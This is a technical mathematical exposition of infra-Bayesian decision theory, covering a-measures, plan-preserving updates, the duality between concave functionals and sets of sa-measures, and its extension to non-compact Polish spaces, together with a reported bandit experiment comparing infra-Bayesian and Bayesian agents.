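To keep the plan, we can value a payoff f on L by the lower expectation of the function that equals f on L and 1 on z. Writing p(f|L) for the expectation of f under p conditioned on L, this is

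min( 0.8·p(f|L) + 0.2, 0.4·q(f|L) + 0.6 ).

Mixtures of p and q never do worse than both, so we can ignore them. The expression equals 0.2 when f is 0 and 1 when f is 1. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 restores the usual values for these two constants without changing how the agent ranks its options:

Λ(f) = min( p(f|L), 0.5·q(f|L) + 0.5 ).

The bet on x is now worth 0.5 and the sure payment 0.3, so the agent still prefers to bet.

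If we halve the bet, its value falls only to 0.375, whereas a positively homogeneous functional would give 0.25. Every lower expectation over a credal set is positively homogeneous, so no credal set on L has these values. In general, a bet that pays t on x is worth the smaller of 0.75t and 0.5. When t is below 2/3, p is the worse belief and the value grows with t. Above 2/3, q is the worse belief, and raising the stake adds nothing because the bet never pays under q.

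The functional also fails to add constants. Half the bet plus a sure 0.5 is worth 0.75, not 0.875. But it is still monotone and concave, where concavity means that

Λ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ tΛ(f) + (1 − t)Λ(g) for t between 0 and 1.

Any minimum of linear functions plus constants has this property.

### The value of what did not happen

The updated functional depends on the value we gave to z, although the agent already knows that z did not occur. Repeating the calculation with other values of z gives:

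| Value of z | Updated value of f | Bet of 1 on x | Bet of 1 on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | min( 2p(f\|L), q(f\|L) ) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | min( (4/3)p(f\|L), (2/3)q(f\|L) + 1/3 ) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | min( p(f\|L), 0.5q(f\|L) + 0.5 ) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If z is worthless, the worst case is q, which makes z likely, so the agent bets on y, the outcome in L that q makes more likely. If z is worth 1, the worst case is p, and the agent bets on x. With a single belief, the value of z can't change the bet, because it adds the same constant to every option. Normalisation removes that constant and leaves ordinary conditioning.

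An infra-Bayesian update therefore needs both an event and a function g that gives the value of outcomes outside that event. Setting g = 0 gives the closest analogy with conditional probability and keeps the functional positively homogeneous. But it also means the agent no longer cares about histories that its observation has ruled out, so it may depart from a plan it made when it did care about them.

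Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard problem in decision theory, shows what an agent can lose in this way. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and takes it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Suppose his prediction is right 99% of the time, and that death is worth 0, arriving and paying 0.4, and arriving without paying 0.5. If we condition each policy's expected value on arrival, paying is worth 0.4 and refusing 0.5, so the agent refuses. Appel's solution keeps each policy's probability of arrival in the calculation, so paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Rescaling both values by the same factor preserves the agent's reason to pay, but dividing each by its own policy's probability of arrival removes it.

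### Measures with a constant attached

In the updated functional, q contributes a measure of total mass 0.5 and a constant of 0.5. Such a pair (m, b), where m is a nonnegative measure and b ≥ 0 is a number, is called an a-measure. Its value on a function f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. An ordinary belief μ is the a-measure (μ, 0).

When L occurs, we cut m down to L and move the value of the lost part into the constant:

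(m, b) → ( m restricted to L, b + the integral of g with respect to m outside L ).

With g = 1, p becomes the measure with mass 0.6 on x and 0.2 on y, together with the constant 0.2. For q, the masses are 0 and 0.4 and the constant is 0.6. To normalise, we subtract 0.2 from both constants and divide everything by 0.8. This gives masses 0.75 and 0.25 with constant 0 for p, and masses 0 and 0.5 with constant 0.5 for q.

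In general, normalisation subtracts Λ(0) and divides by Λ(1) − Λ(0), so that Λ(0) = 0 and Λ(1) = 1. It fails when these two values are equal, in which case nothing the agent does on L can improve its worst case. This is analogous to conditioning a single belief on an event of probability 0. With g = 0 the failure happens more easily, since it only takes one belief in the credal set that gives L probability 0.

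Different sets of a-measures can define the same functional. As with credal sets, we can close a set or add mixtures without changing any worst case, but sets of a-measures have a further redundancy. Call a pair (m, b) an sa-measure if m is a finite signed measure and b is at least the total mass of m's negative part. These are exactly the pairs for which m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every continuous f with values in [0,1], so adding an sa-measure to an a-measure never lowers the value it assigns to any such f.

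For example, take the sa-measure with mass 0.25 on x, mass −0.25 on y and constant 0.25. Adding it to the updated version of p gives mass 1 on x, none on y, and constant 0.25. The result is another a-measure, and it assigns every f a value at least as high as the updated version of p does. Adding an a-measure could not have produced it, because the mass on y went down. The upper completion of a set contains all sums of an element of the set and an sa-measure. A minimal point is an element that we cannot write as another element plus a nonzero sa-measure, and only the minimal points affect the worst case.

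Signed measures are needed only because the functions take values in [0,1]. Appel later allowed all bounded continuous functions, and upper completion then only increases the constant b.

### The duality between functionals and sets

Appel's 2020 exposition proves a duality for compact metric spaces X. Let Λ be a concave, monotone and uniformly continuous functional on the continuous functions with values in [0,1], with Λ(0) = 0 and Λ(1) = 1. Then there is exactly one nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set H of sa-measures with

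Λ(f) = inf m(f) + b, over all (m, b) in H,

and the minimal points of H are all a-measures. Explicitly, H contains every pair (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ Λ(f) for all f. In the other direction, any set with these properties defines such a functional, provided that the infimum is uniformly continuous and normalised. Appel calls either object an infradistribution, or an inframeasure if it need not be normalised.

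The theorem is easiest to picture when X has a single point. A function on X is then a number t in [0,1], and Λ is a continuous, nondecreasing, concave curve from (0,0) to (1,1), such as t, √t or min(2t, 1). The a-measures in H are lines on or above the curve, with slope m and intercept b. A one-point space has only one credal set, which gives the diagonal Λ(t) = t.

The curve √t also shows why the theorem needs an infimum. Its tangent at s > 0 has slope 1/(2√s) and intercept √s/2. These intercepts tend to 0 as s → 0, but none equals 0. Continuity is needed too, because if Λ(0) = 0 and Λ(t) = (1 + t)/2 for t > 0, then Λ is concave and nondecreasing, but every line above it has an intercept of at least ½, so the infimum of these lines at 0 is not Λ(0).

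For general X, the role of the tangents falls to the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform. For each signed measure m, let

b*(m) = sup ( Λ(f) − m(f) ), over continuous f with values in [0,1].

Up to signs, b*(m) is the conjugate of Λ. It is the smallest constant b for which m + b ≥ Λ everywhere, so H is the set of pairs (m, b) with b ≥ b*(m). We need to show that for every f₀ and every ε > 0, some pair (m, b) in H satisfies m(f₀) + b < Λ(f₀) + ε.

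Consider the pairs (f, r) with r ≤ Λ(f), which form the region on and below the graph of Λ. The region is convex because Λ is concave, and closed because Λ is continuous. The point (f₀, Λ(f₀) + ε) lies outside it. By the separation form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, there are a continuous linear functional ψ on C(X) and numbers c and k such that

ψ(f) + cr ≤ k on the region, and ψ(f₀) + c(Λ(f₀) + ε) > k.

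The point (f₀, Λ(f₀)) belongs to the region, so comparing the two inequalities at f₀ gives c > 0. Dividing by c and setting m = −ψ/c and b = k/c, we get Λ(f) ≤ m(f) + b for every f, and m(f₀) + b < Λ(f₀) + ε. By the Riesz–Markov theorem for signed measures, m is integration against a finite signed measure.

So far m may have a negative part, and monotonicity lets us remove it. Write m = m⁺ − m⁻, where m⁺ and m⁻ are nonnegative measures concentrated on disjoint sets. Given f, choose a continuous g ≥ f with values in [0,1] that is close to f on most of the mass of m⁺ and close to 1 on most of the mass of m⁻. Then Λ(f) ≤ Λ(g) ≤ m(g) + b, and with a suitable g the right-hand side comes as close as we like to m⁺(f) + b − m⁻(1). Hence

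Λ(f) ≤ m⁺(f) + (b − m⁻(1)).

Taking f = 0 shows that the constant b − m⁻(1) is nonnegative, so (m⁺, b − m⁻(1)) is an a-measure in H. Since f is at most 1, the value of f under this a-measure is at most its value under (m, b). The infimum of the value of f is therefore the same over the a-measures in H as over all of H.

To prove uniqueness, suppose another closed, convex and upper-complete set H′ gives the same functional. Then H′ is contained in H. If some (m₀, b₀) in H were missing from H′, some continuous linear functional would have a strictly smaller value at (m₀, b₀) than its infimum over H′. By the earlier theorem on weak-*-continuous functionals, this functional has the form m(g) + cb with g in C(X). It must be nonnegative on every sa-measure, since otherwise adding ever larger multiples of one to an element of H′ would make the infimum −∞. Applying it to (δₓ, 0) gives g(x) ≥ 0, and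 applying it to (−δₓ, 1) gives g(x) ≤ c. If c were 0, the functional would be 0 everywhere and could not separate (m₀, b₀) from H′. So f = g/c is continuous with values in [0,1], and m₀(f) + b₀ < Λ(f), which contradicts (m₀, b₀) being in H.

Particular properties of the functional correspond to properties of the set:

| Functional | Set |
|---|---|
| Concave | Convex and closed |
| Monotone | Every minimal point is an a-measure |
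| Defined only for functions with values in [0,1] | Upper-complete |
| Lipschitz: \|Λ(f) − Λ(g)\| ≤ c‖f − g‖ for some c | The measures in the minimal points have bounded total mass |
| Λ(0) = 0 | The infimum of b is 0 |
| Λ(1) = 1 | The infimum of m(1) + b is 1 |
| Positively homogeneous | The a-measures with b = 0 are enough to define Λ |
| Positively homogeneous and adds constants | The a-measures (μ, 0), for μ in a credal set, are enough |
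| Linear | The only minimal point is (μ, 0), for one belief μ |

An infimum of linear functions plus constants is concave even if the set is not convex, so requiring convexity and closure only picks out one set among all those with the same infimum. Uniform continuity is not listed because Appel imposes it directly on the functional. The function √t is uniformly continuous but not Lipschitz, and its tangents have unbounded slopes.

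The last row is the Riesz–Markov theorem for beliefs. If Λ respects mixtures and Λ(0) = 0, it extends from functions with values in [0,1] to a positive linear functional on C(X), which is the expectation under exactly one belief μ. Any pair (m, b) in H then satisfies m(f) − μ(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f, so (m, b) is the sum of (μ, 0) and the sa-measure (m − μ, b). The duality already relies on the version of the theorem for signed measures, so this isn't a new proof.

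Appel requires uniform continuity rather than the Lipschitz property because a limit of uniformly continuous functionals is uniformly continuous, but a limit of Lipschitz ones may not be Lipschitz. Here the distance between two infradistributions is the largest gap between their values on any continuous f with values in [0,1]. For ordinary beliefs this distance is total variation, so it is a poor choice for generalising weak-* closeness. Appel's later work uses metrics that limit the steepness of the test functions.

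### Updating on a fuzzy event

To update on L, we join a function f on L to a function g outside it and apply the functional to the result. The duality only covers continuous functions, so the joined function must be continuous. With f = 1 and g = 0, it is the indicator of L, so L must be clopen. This is no restriction for an agent that receives one of finitely many observations at each step, because any finite history it has observed corresponds to a prefix event, which is clopen. But on [0,1], which is connected, the requirement rules out every informative event.

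Moving to the measure side of the duality doesn't get round this, even though we can restrict a measure to any Borel set, because sets of beliefs with the same lower expectations for continuous functions can disagree about sharp events. For example, the point masses at ½ + 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4, … all give the event "greater than ½" probability 1, but the closure of this set also contains the point mass at ½, which gives the event probability 0. The duality treats the set and its closure as the same hypothesis, so it can't assign the event a lower probability that is correct for both. Appel considered allowing all bounded measurable functions, but the dual objects would then include measures that are only finitely additive.

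His solution for compact spaces is to replace the event with a continuous function L from X to [0,1], where L(x) is the probability that the agent makes its observation if the true point is x. We can picture an extra outcome, "observed" or "not observed", attached to each point. The event "observed" is clopen in the enlarged space, so we can update on it as before. In terms of X alone, the update is

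Λ(f | L, g) = [ Λ(Lf + (1 − L)g) − Λ((1 − L)g) ] / [ Λ(L + (1 − L)g) − Λ((1 − L)g) ].

On an a-measure, the raw update multiplies the measure by L and adds the integral of (1 − L)g to the constant. Updating on L and then on L′ with the same g is equivalent to updating once on LL′, since joining f to g twice gives LL′f + (1 − LL′)g, so the order of the observations does not matter.

For the battery whose charge should be at least 0.2, let L rise linearly from 0 at a charge of 0.19 to 1 at a charge of 0.2. If the agent's belief about the charge is uniform on [0,1], the expectation of L is 0.805, compared with a probability of 0.8 for the sharp event. After the update, a charge above 0.6 has probability 0.497, compared with 0.5 under ordinary conditioning. For a single belief with no point mass at the threshold, we can make the error as small as we like by narrowing the ramp. This can fail for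 a credal set, because if the set contains the point mass at every charge, some belief in it is concentrated inside the ramp, however narrow the ramp is. A fuzzy event is therefore best read as a model of an imprecise sensor. If it is used to approximate a sharp threshold, the error depends on the largest probability that any belief in the set gives to the ramp.

### Updating a prior over hypotheses

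The denominator in the update formula replaces the probability of the event L. It is the difference between the best and worst values the agent can get by varying its payoff on L while g stays fixed. For a single belief, it equals the probability of L, whatever g is. In the example with p and q, it is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 when z is worth 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

The stake also determines the new weights when an agent updates a prior over several infradistributions. If hypothesis Λᵢ has prior weight wᵢ, updating the mixture gives a mixture of the updated hypotheses, with new weights proportional to wᵢ times the stake of Λᵢ on L. This reduces to Bayes' rule when every hypothesis is a single belief. If the agent's choices on L make no difference under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has stake 0, so its new weight is 0.

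This rule affects the defence of worst-case reasoning that relied on giving vague hypotheses little weight. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to a fair coin and 0.1 to the hypothesis that anything can happen, and then observes a particular string of four flips. The fair coin's stake is 1/16. If all other strings were worth a constant c between 0 and 1, the vague hypothesis has stake c, because it allows that this string was certain to occur. For c = 1, the new weights are in the ratio 0.056 to 0.1, so the vague hypothesis has 64% of the weight. After ten flips it has 99%. For c = 0, the vague hypothesis loses all its weight after the first flip.

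The update is still correct, since it reproduces the agent's original ranking of plans. Under the fair coin, the agent's plan for one particular string of ten flips hardly affects its expected value, but under the vague hypothesis that plan can determine the whole worst-case expected value. If all the options on L have the same worst possible outcome, the vague hypothesis still doesn't affect the choice. If their worst outcomes differ, the agent may behave almost as cautiously as if the vague hypothesis were its only one, even when that hypothesis has a small prior weight. To avoid this, the agent needs vague hypotheses that at least bound the probability of long strings.

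### What was known before

Economists and mathematicians had studied non-homogeneous concave functionals for years before infra-Bayesianism. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced variational preferences in 2006. An agent with these preferences values f at the minimum of E_μ[f] + c(μ) over all beliefs μ, where c(μ) ≥ 0 is a penalty for considering μ. Convex risk measures in mathematical finance have the same form with the sign reversed. In both cases we can read each belief and its penalty as an a-measure whose measure has total mass 1, so adding a constant to f adds the same constant to the minimum, but scaling f may not scale the minimum by the same factor. The updated functional for p and q lies outside this class because the measure that comes from q has mass 0.5.

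Peng had also developed analogues of much of probability theory for nonlinear expectations. Appel says that he and Kosoy found this work, and the literature on imprecise probability, only after arriving at similar ideas independently. He calls the basic theorems about minimal points elementary and expects that more general versions exist in convex analysis. He claims novelty for the extra constant attached to each measure, which gives an update rule that keeps the agent to its plans, and for the treatment of environments, which connects the theory to reinforcement learning.

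The first claim needs qualification, because in 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied rules that rank choices after an event by holding fixed the payoffs outside it, as g does here. The constant makes the result easy to store and to update again. After any number of observations, the agent needs only a measure on the histories consistent with them and one number for each extreme point of its original set.

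### Agents that use the update

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues tested agents that store a belief in this way. Their program represents an infradistribution by finitely many a-measures, the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points. It combines hypotheses either by averaging them with prior weights or by taking their union, in which case the worst hypothesis determines the expected value. The raw update is linear in the a-measure, so it creates no new extreme points and the program needs to update only the stored ones. At each step the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite grid, follows the policy with the highest value, and updates. It uses its own return function as g, so the constants record the return its policy would have received on the excluded histories.

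As a check, the agent was given a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and prior as a Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically on four two-armed bandit problems.

They then considered arms whose chances of paying 1 could change arbitrarily at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its regret per step is at most 0.3, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can have a regret of 0.5. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and an agent certain of the wrong corner chooses the first arm. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the region would also favour the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian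 agent can do without a prior here, but not that every reasonable prior does worse.

Another test used Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the worst-case rule contributed nothing because there was no uncertainty for it to act on. The agent succeeded because it evaluated whole policies with a model in which the prediction depends on the policy.

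In the most informative experiment, the better-paying of two arms can be a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each use of the better-paying arm can also lose 1000. The reported regrets are for runs of 100 steps, with a 1% chance of this loss per use. All the agents have a prior over which arm pays better, but only the Bayesian agents have one over whether the world is safe or risky. Greedy agents take the action with the highest current value, and agents using Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random from their current belief and act as if it were true.

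| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
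| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its caution leads it to choose the worse arm almost every time. This increases average regret even if we count the rare disasters. Always using the arm that is better in safe worlds would give a regret of 960 in the 1% of worlds that are risky and 0 in the rest, an average of 9.6, while always using the other arm gives an average of 39.6.

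The two strategies perform equally well when 4% of worlds are risky. So once a greedy Bayesian agent knows which arm gives more reward, it makes the same cautious choice as the infra-Bayesian agent if its prior probability of risk is above 4%. The large differences in the table arise because the Bayesian agent's prior is 1% in a population where 99% of worlds are risky. They show how much a confident error can hurt performance, but a designer who suspected such an error could also protect a Bayesian agent by raising its prior to just above 4%.

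All these problems have finitely many outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses, and the program handles only nonnegative measures. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of steps. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since no agent can learn which arm is better if the arms' probabilities may change arbitrarily.

### Whether the formalism is worth its weight

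A common complaint about infra-Bayesianism is that it requires a lot of mathematics and produces few results. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* skips most of the mathematics and compares the guarantees the two theories can give about an agent's performance in general environments. Such guarantees were the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism. According to the paper, the guarantees proved so far are weak, although the theory may bring the question closer to an answer. In a less technical review, the same author adds that much of the work consists of definitions and conjectures, and advises newcomers to try the original problems in their own way first.

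Kosoy replies that the theory already distinguishes between agents that classical theory doesn't. In some repeated Newcomb-like games, a classical reinforcement learner fails to converge to the best reward, but an infra-Bayesian learner does converge to it if the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. She concedes that this is a property to aim for and not an algorithm, and thinks that working out the mathematics is a better way to gain understanding than informal argument. Appel has said he expects the more cumbersome parts of the formalism to become simpler.

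After this exchange, Appel and Kosoy, and Kosoy and Pathak, proved regret bounds that give much stronger evidence that worst-case hypotheses can support a theory of learning. But these bounds are for credal sets, so they do little to justify the more general functionals. Kosoy has written that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule, and that it is unclear how general the hypotheses need to be.

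The case for a-measures is therefore narrower than the case for infra-Bayesianism as a whole, because an agent that commits to a policy at the start can manage with a credal set. An agent that wants to replan after each observation without contradicting its earlier plans has to keep track of the value of excluded histories in some form. In the example with p and q, no credal set on the remaining outcomes could record that value.

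## Working on spaces that are not compact

In the earlier sections, compactness guaranteed that every sequence of beliefs has a convergent subsequence, that every credal set contains a worst belief, and that every suitable functional comes from a measure. Waiting times, sums of money and observations with infinitely many possible values lead to spaces that are not compact, such as the natural numbers and the real line. Both are Polish spaces, meaning that they have a countable dense subset and a metric in which every Cauchy sequence converges. (The terms of a Cauchy sequence eventually stay as close together as we like.) We set the distance between any two distinct natural numbers to 1, so every function on them is continuous and only the finite sets are compact.

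A continuous function on a space that is not compact may be unbounded and have no finite expectation. We therefore replace C(X) with C_b(X), the set of bounded continuous functions. Beliefs converge in the weak-* topology when the expectation of every function in C_b(X) converges.

### Probability that escapes to infinity

Suppose the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … converged to a belief μ. For any fixed k, the indicator of {k} has expectation 0 under every point mass after the kth, so μ({k}) = 0. By countable additivity, μ has total mass 0, but a belief must have total mass 1. The same argument shows that no subsequence converges to a belief.

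This failure is easy to miss if all the test functions tend to 0 at infinity. The expectations of such functions under the point masses all converge to 0, so the limit is the zero measure. If half the probability stays at 1 and the other half moves off to infinity, the limit has total mass ½. *Topologies and measures II* (Fremlin, 2015) gives a version of the Riesz theorem for functions that vanish at infinity on a locally compact space. It yields a finite measure, but the constant function 1 vanishes at infinity only if the space is compact, so we have to check separately that the total mass is 1.

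We can rule out escaping mass by requiring tightness. A set of beliefs is tight if for every ε > 0 there is a single compact set whose probability is at least 1 − ε under every belief in the set. By Prokhorov's theorem, a set of beliefs on a Polish space is tight exactly when every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to some belief. For example, the beliefs under which a waiting time has mean at most 10 form a tight set, because by Markov's inequality the probability of a wait of more than 1000 is at most 0.01 under each of them. The normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 2, 3, … do not form a tight set, since the probability of any bounded interval tends to 0 as the standard deviation grows.

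We can also test tightness with functions. Delbaen (2022) proves in *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces* that a set of beliefs is tight exactly when, for every sequence of bounded continuous functions that decreases to 0 at every point, the largest expectation over the set also tends to 0. On the natural numbers, we only need to check the functions h_n that equal 0 at 1, …, n and 1 afterwards. The expectation of h_n is the probability of a number greater than n. For the set of all point masses, the largest expectation of h_n is 1 for every n, so the set is not tight.

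A best policy can exist even when the space of histories is not compact. Suppose an agent has finitely many actions, but each observation can be any natural number. There are still only countably many finite histories, so the policies form a compact set by the same diagonal argument as before. If policies converge to a policy π, the probability of each finite history converges to its probability under π. For each length, these limiting probabilities add up to 1, so no mass escapes and the beliefs about infinite histories converge. A best policy therefore exists for every bounded continuous utility. If the agent faces a set of environments, its worst-case value is an infimum of continuous functions of the policy, so it is upper semicontinuous and still attains a maximum.

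### A linear functional with no measure

Let Φ(f) be the limit of f(n) for every convergent sequence f. This functional is linear and positive, and Φ(1) = 1. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, we can extend it to all bounded sequences while keeping Φ(f) between the lower and upper limits of f. The extension is not unique. For example, Φ(0, 1, 0, 1, …) can be any number from 0 to 1.

No countably additive measure has these values as its expectations. The indicator of each {k} has limit 0, so each point would have measure 0, while the whole space would have measure 1.

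As on the real line, the proof of the Riesz–Markov theorem fails at the step that uses Dini's theorem. The functions h_n decrease to 0 at every point, but Φ(h_n) = 1 for every n.

The Daniell–Stone condition requires that Φ(f_k) → 0 whenever the functions f_k decrease to 0 at every point, which Dini's theorem guarantees on a compact space. Fremlin states that, for any topological space X, the positive linear functionals on C_b(X) that satisfy this condition correspond exactly to the finite measures on the Baire sets. On a metric space the Baire sets are the Borel sets, so adding the condition restores the theorem for beliefs.

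On the natural numbers, it is enough to check the condition for the functions h_n. If the f_k decrease to 0, then for every n

Φ(f_k) ≤ ‖f₁‖·Φ(h_n) + max(f_k(1), …, f_k(n)).

We first choose n to make the first term small, and then k to make the second small.

Another way to restore the theorem is to apply Φ only to functions with compact support. Majer and Mantegazza show that Dini's theorem still works in this case, because the increasing sums in the proof vanish outside the support of their limit. But the limit at infinity is 0 for every function with compact support, so the theorem represents this functional by the zero measure. Anyone who applies this version to a functional on C_b(X) should check that the resulting measure has total mass Φ(1).

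### The same failure for worst-case expectations

On the natural numbers, let Λ(f) be the lower limit of f(n) as n → ∞. This functional is concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz, meaning that |Λ(f) − Λ(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖. On a compact space, a functional with these properties and Λ(0) = 0 would be the infimum over a set of a-measures.

Suppose an a-measure (m, b) lies above Λ, so that m(f) + b ≥ Λ(f) for every f. Since Λ(h_n) = 1, we have m(h_n) + b ≥ 1 for every n. But m(h_n) is the mass that m gives to the numbers after n, and this mass tends to 0 by countable additivity. So b ≥ 1, and the a-measure gives the constant function 0 a value of at least 1, although Λ(0) = 0. The same argument with c·h_n gives b ≥ c for every c > 0, so no a-measure lies above Λ.

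Appel reported that this example exposed an error in his earlier proof of the duality. The proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to find a separating linear functional that is continuous in the sup norm, and on a compact space the Riesz–Markov theorem turns that functional into a measure. On the natural numbers, the separating functional may instead be an extension of the limit at infinity. Appel traced the error to using the wrong topology on C_b(X). The duality for compact spaces is unaffected, because the sup norm gives the correct topology there.

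### Continuity along decreasing functions

Λ is continuous from above if Λ(f_n) → Λ(f) whenever the functions f_n in C_b(X) decrease at every point to a function f in C_b(X). If Λ is linear, subtracting f turns this into the Daniell–Stone condition. The lower limit is not continuous from above, because h_n decreases to 0 but Λ(h_n) = 1 for every n.

Appel's repaired theorem states that a concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz functional with Λ(0) ≥ 0 is an infimum over a-measures exactly when it is continuous along decreasing families. His definition of such a family needs a small correction because it uses the greatest lower bound among continuous functions, which may lie below the pointwise limit. On the real line, the functions max(0, 1 − n|x|) all equal 1 at x = 0, but the only nonnegative continuous function below all of them is 0. Under his definition, the point mass at 0 would therefore fail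 the continuity condition, which it should satisfy. Using pointwise limits instead fixes this.

Nendel (in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b*, 2022) and Delbaen prove the corresponding result for sequences on any Polish space, without the Lipschitz condition. They work with convex functionals and suprema, as is usual in finance, so their "continuity from below" corresponds to continuity from above in this report. In *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (2015), Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi had obtained such representations from a stronger continuity condition. According to Nendel, it took almost a decade to settle whether the weaker condition was enough.

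Delbaen's proof places X inside a compact metric space K. For the natural numbers, K can have one extra point, ∞. The duality on K represents Λ on the functions that extend continuously to K, but some of its a-measures may put mass on the added points. These points form a countable union of compact sets L₁, L₂, …. For each L_i there is a continuous function φ on K that equals 1 on L_i and lies in [0,1) everywhere else. On X, the powers φᵐ decrease to 0, so continuity from above gives

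Λ(g + cφᵐ) → Λ(g) as m → ∞, for every c > 0.

If an a-measure gives L_i mass at least ε, its value on g + cφᵐ is at least cε higher than its value on g. Such a-measures therefore cannot account for Λ(g + cφᵐ) being close to Λ(g), so this must be due to a-measures with less mass on L_i. A category argument then shows that the a-measures with no mass on any L_i are enough to represent Λ on functions that extend to K. Every function in C_b(X) is a decreasing limit of such functions, so continuity from above extends the representation to all of C_b(X).

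For the lower limit on the natural numbers, we can take φ(n) = 1 − 1/n. Every power of φ has lower limit 1, so the proof fails where it uses continuity from above.

### The strict topology

The set of a-measures can be too large even when the functional is continuous from above. Let Λ(f) be the infimum of f(n) over all natural numbers n, which represents complete ignorance about the outcome. The point masses represent this functional, and it is continuous from above. But the functions 1 − h_n increase to 1 and each has infimum 0, so Λ is not continuous from below.

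We can exclude such cases by requiring continuity in the strict topology. A sequence f_n converges strictly to f if the f_n are uniformly bounded and converge to f uniformly on every compact set. On a compact space, this is convergence in the sup norm, and on the natural numbers it is pointwise convergence with a uniform bound.

Appel motivates this choice by asking when μ_n(f_n) → μ(f) for every sequence of beliefs μ_n that converges to μ. Strict convergence of f_n to f is exactly what we need. If all the functions have absolute value at most B and the compact set K has probability at least 1 − ε under every μ_n, then

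|μ_n(f_n) − μ(f)| ≤ sup_K |f_n − f| + 2Bε + |μ_n(f) − μ(f)|.

Such a K exists because a convergent sequence of beliefs on a Polish space is tight.

Dini's theorem, applied to one compact set at a time, links strict continuity to the Daniell–Stone condition. If bounded continuous functions decrease pointwise to a continuous limit, they converge uniformly on each compact set, and hence strictly. So every strictly continuous functional is continuous from above. The converse holds for positive linear functionals, because each finite measure on a Polish space has nearly all its mass on some compact set. For these functionals, the Daniell–Stone condition, strict continuity and representation by a finite measure are therefore equivalent.

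For concave functionals, strict continuity is stronger than representation. Appel gives five equivalent conditions for a concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz functional with Λ(0) ≥ 0:

1. For every tolerance and every bound, there is a compact set such that any two functions within the bound that agree on the set have values within the tolerance of each other.
2. Some set of a-measures represents Λ, and Λ is also continuous along increasing families.
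3. Λ is continuous in the strict topology.
4. Some set of a-measures represents Λ, and Λ(f_n) → Λ(f) whenever f_n converges strictly to f.
5. Some set of a-measures represents Λ, and for every number c, the minimal a-measures with constant b ≤ c have compact closure in the weak-* topology.

The first condition allows the compact set to depend on the bound, whereas an earlier version of Appel's theory required a single set for all bounds. The difference matters when, for example, Λ(f) is the infimum of f(n) + n − 1. Every outcome n remains possible, but with a penalty that grows with n. If f lies between −r and r, no n above 2r + 1 can affect the infimum, so finitely many points determine Λ(f). The number of points needed grows with r, so no finite set works for every f.

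On the natural numbers we can compare functionals by adding a gain or a loss of 1 to every outcome after n:

| Functional | Λ(h_n) for large n | Λ(−h_n) for large n | A-measures above Λ, with smallest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation under μ | Near 0 | Near 0 | (μ, 0) |
| Infimum of f(k) + k − 1 | 0 | 0 | Include (δ_k, k − 1) for every k |
| Infimum of f(k) | 0 | −1 | (μ, 0) for every belief μ |
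| Smaller of f(1) and the lower limit | 0 | −1 | Only (δ₁, 0), which does not represent Λ |
| Lower limit | 1 | −1 | None |

The loss column tests continuity from below, the analogous condition for increasing sequences. In general, one has to check losses of every size c. For a concave functional, continuity from below implies continuity from above, because adding h ≥ 0 to f raises the functional's value by no more than subtracting h lowers it.

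Delbaen shows that it is enough to check continuity from below at a single function. He remarks that the same is true of continuity from above, but that has to be checked at every function, as the fourth functional in the table shows. This functional is continuous from above at 0, since its value at f is at most f(1). It is not continuous from above at the indicator of {1}, where its value is 0. The functions that equal 1 at 1, 0 from 2 to n, and 1 afterwards decrease to that indicator, and the functional has value 1 at each of them.

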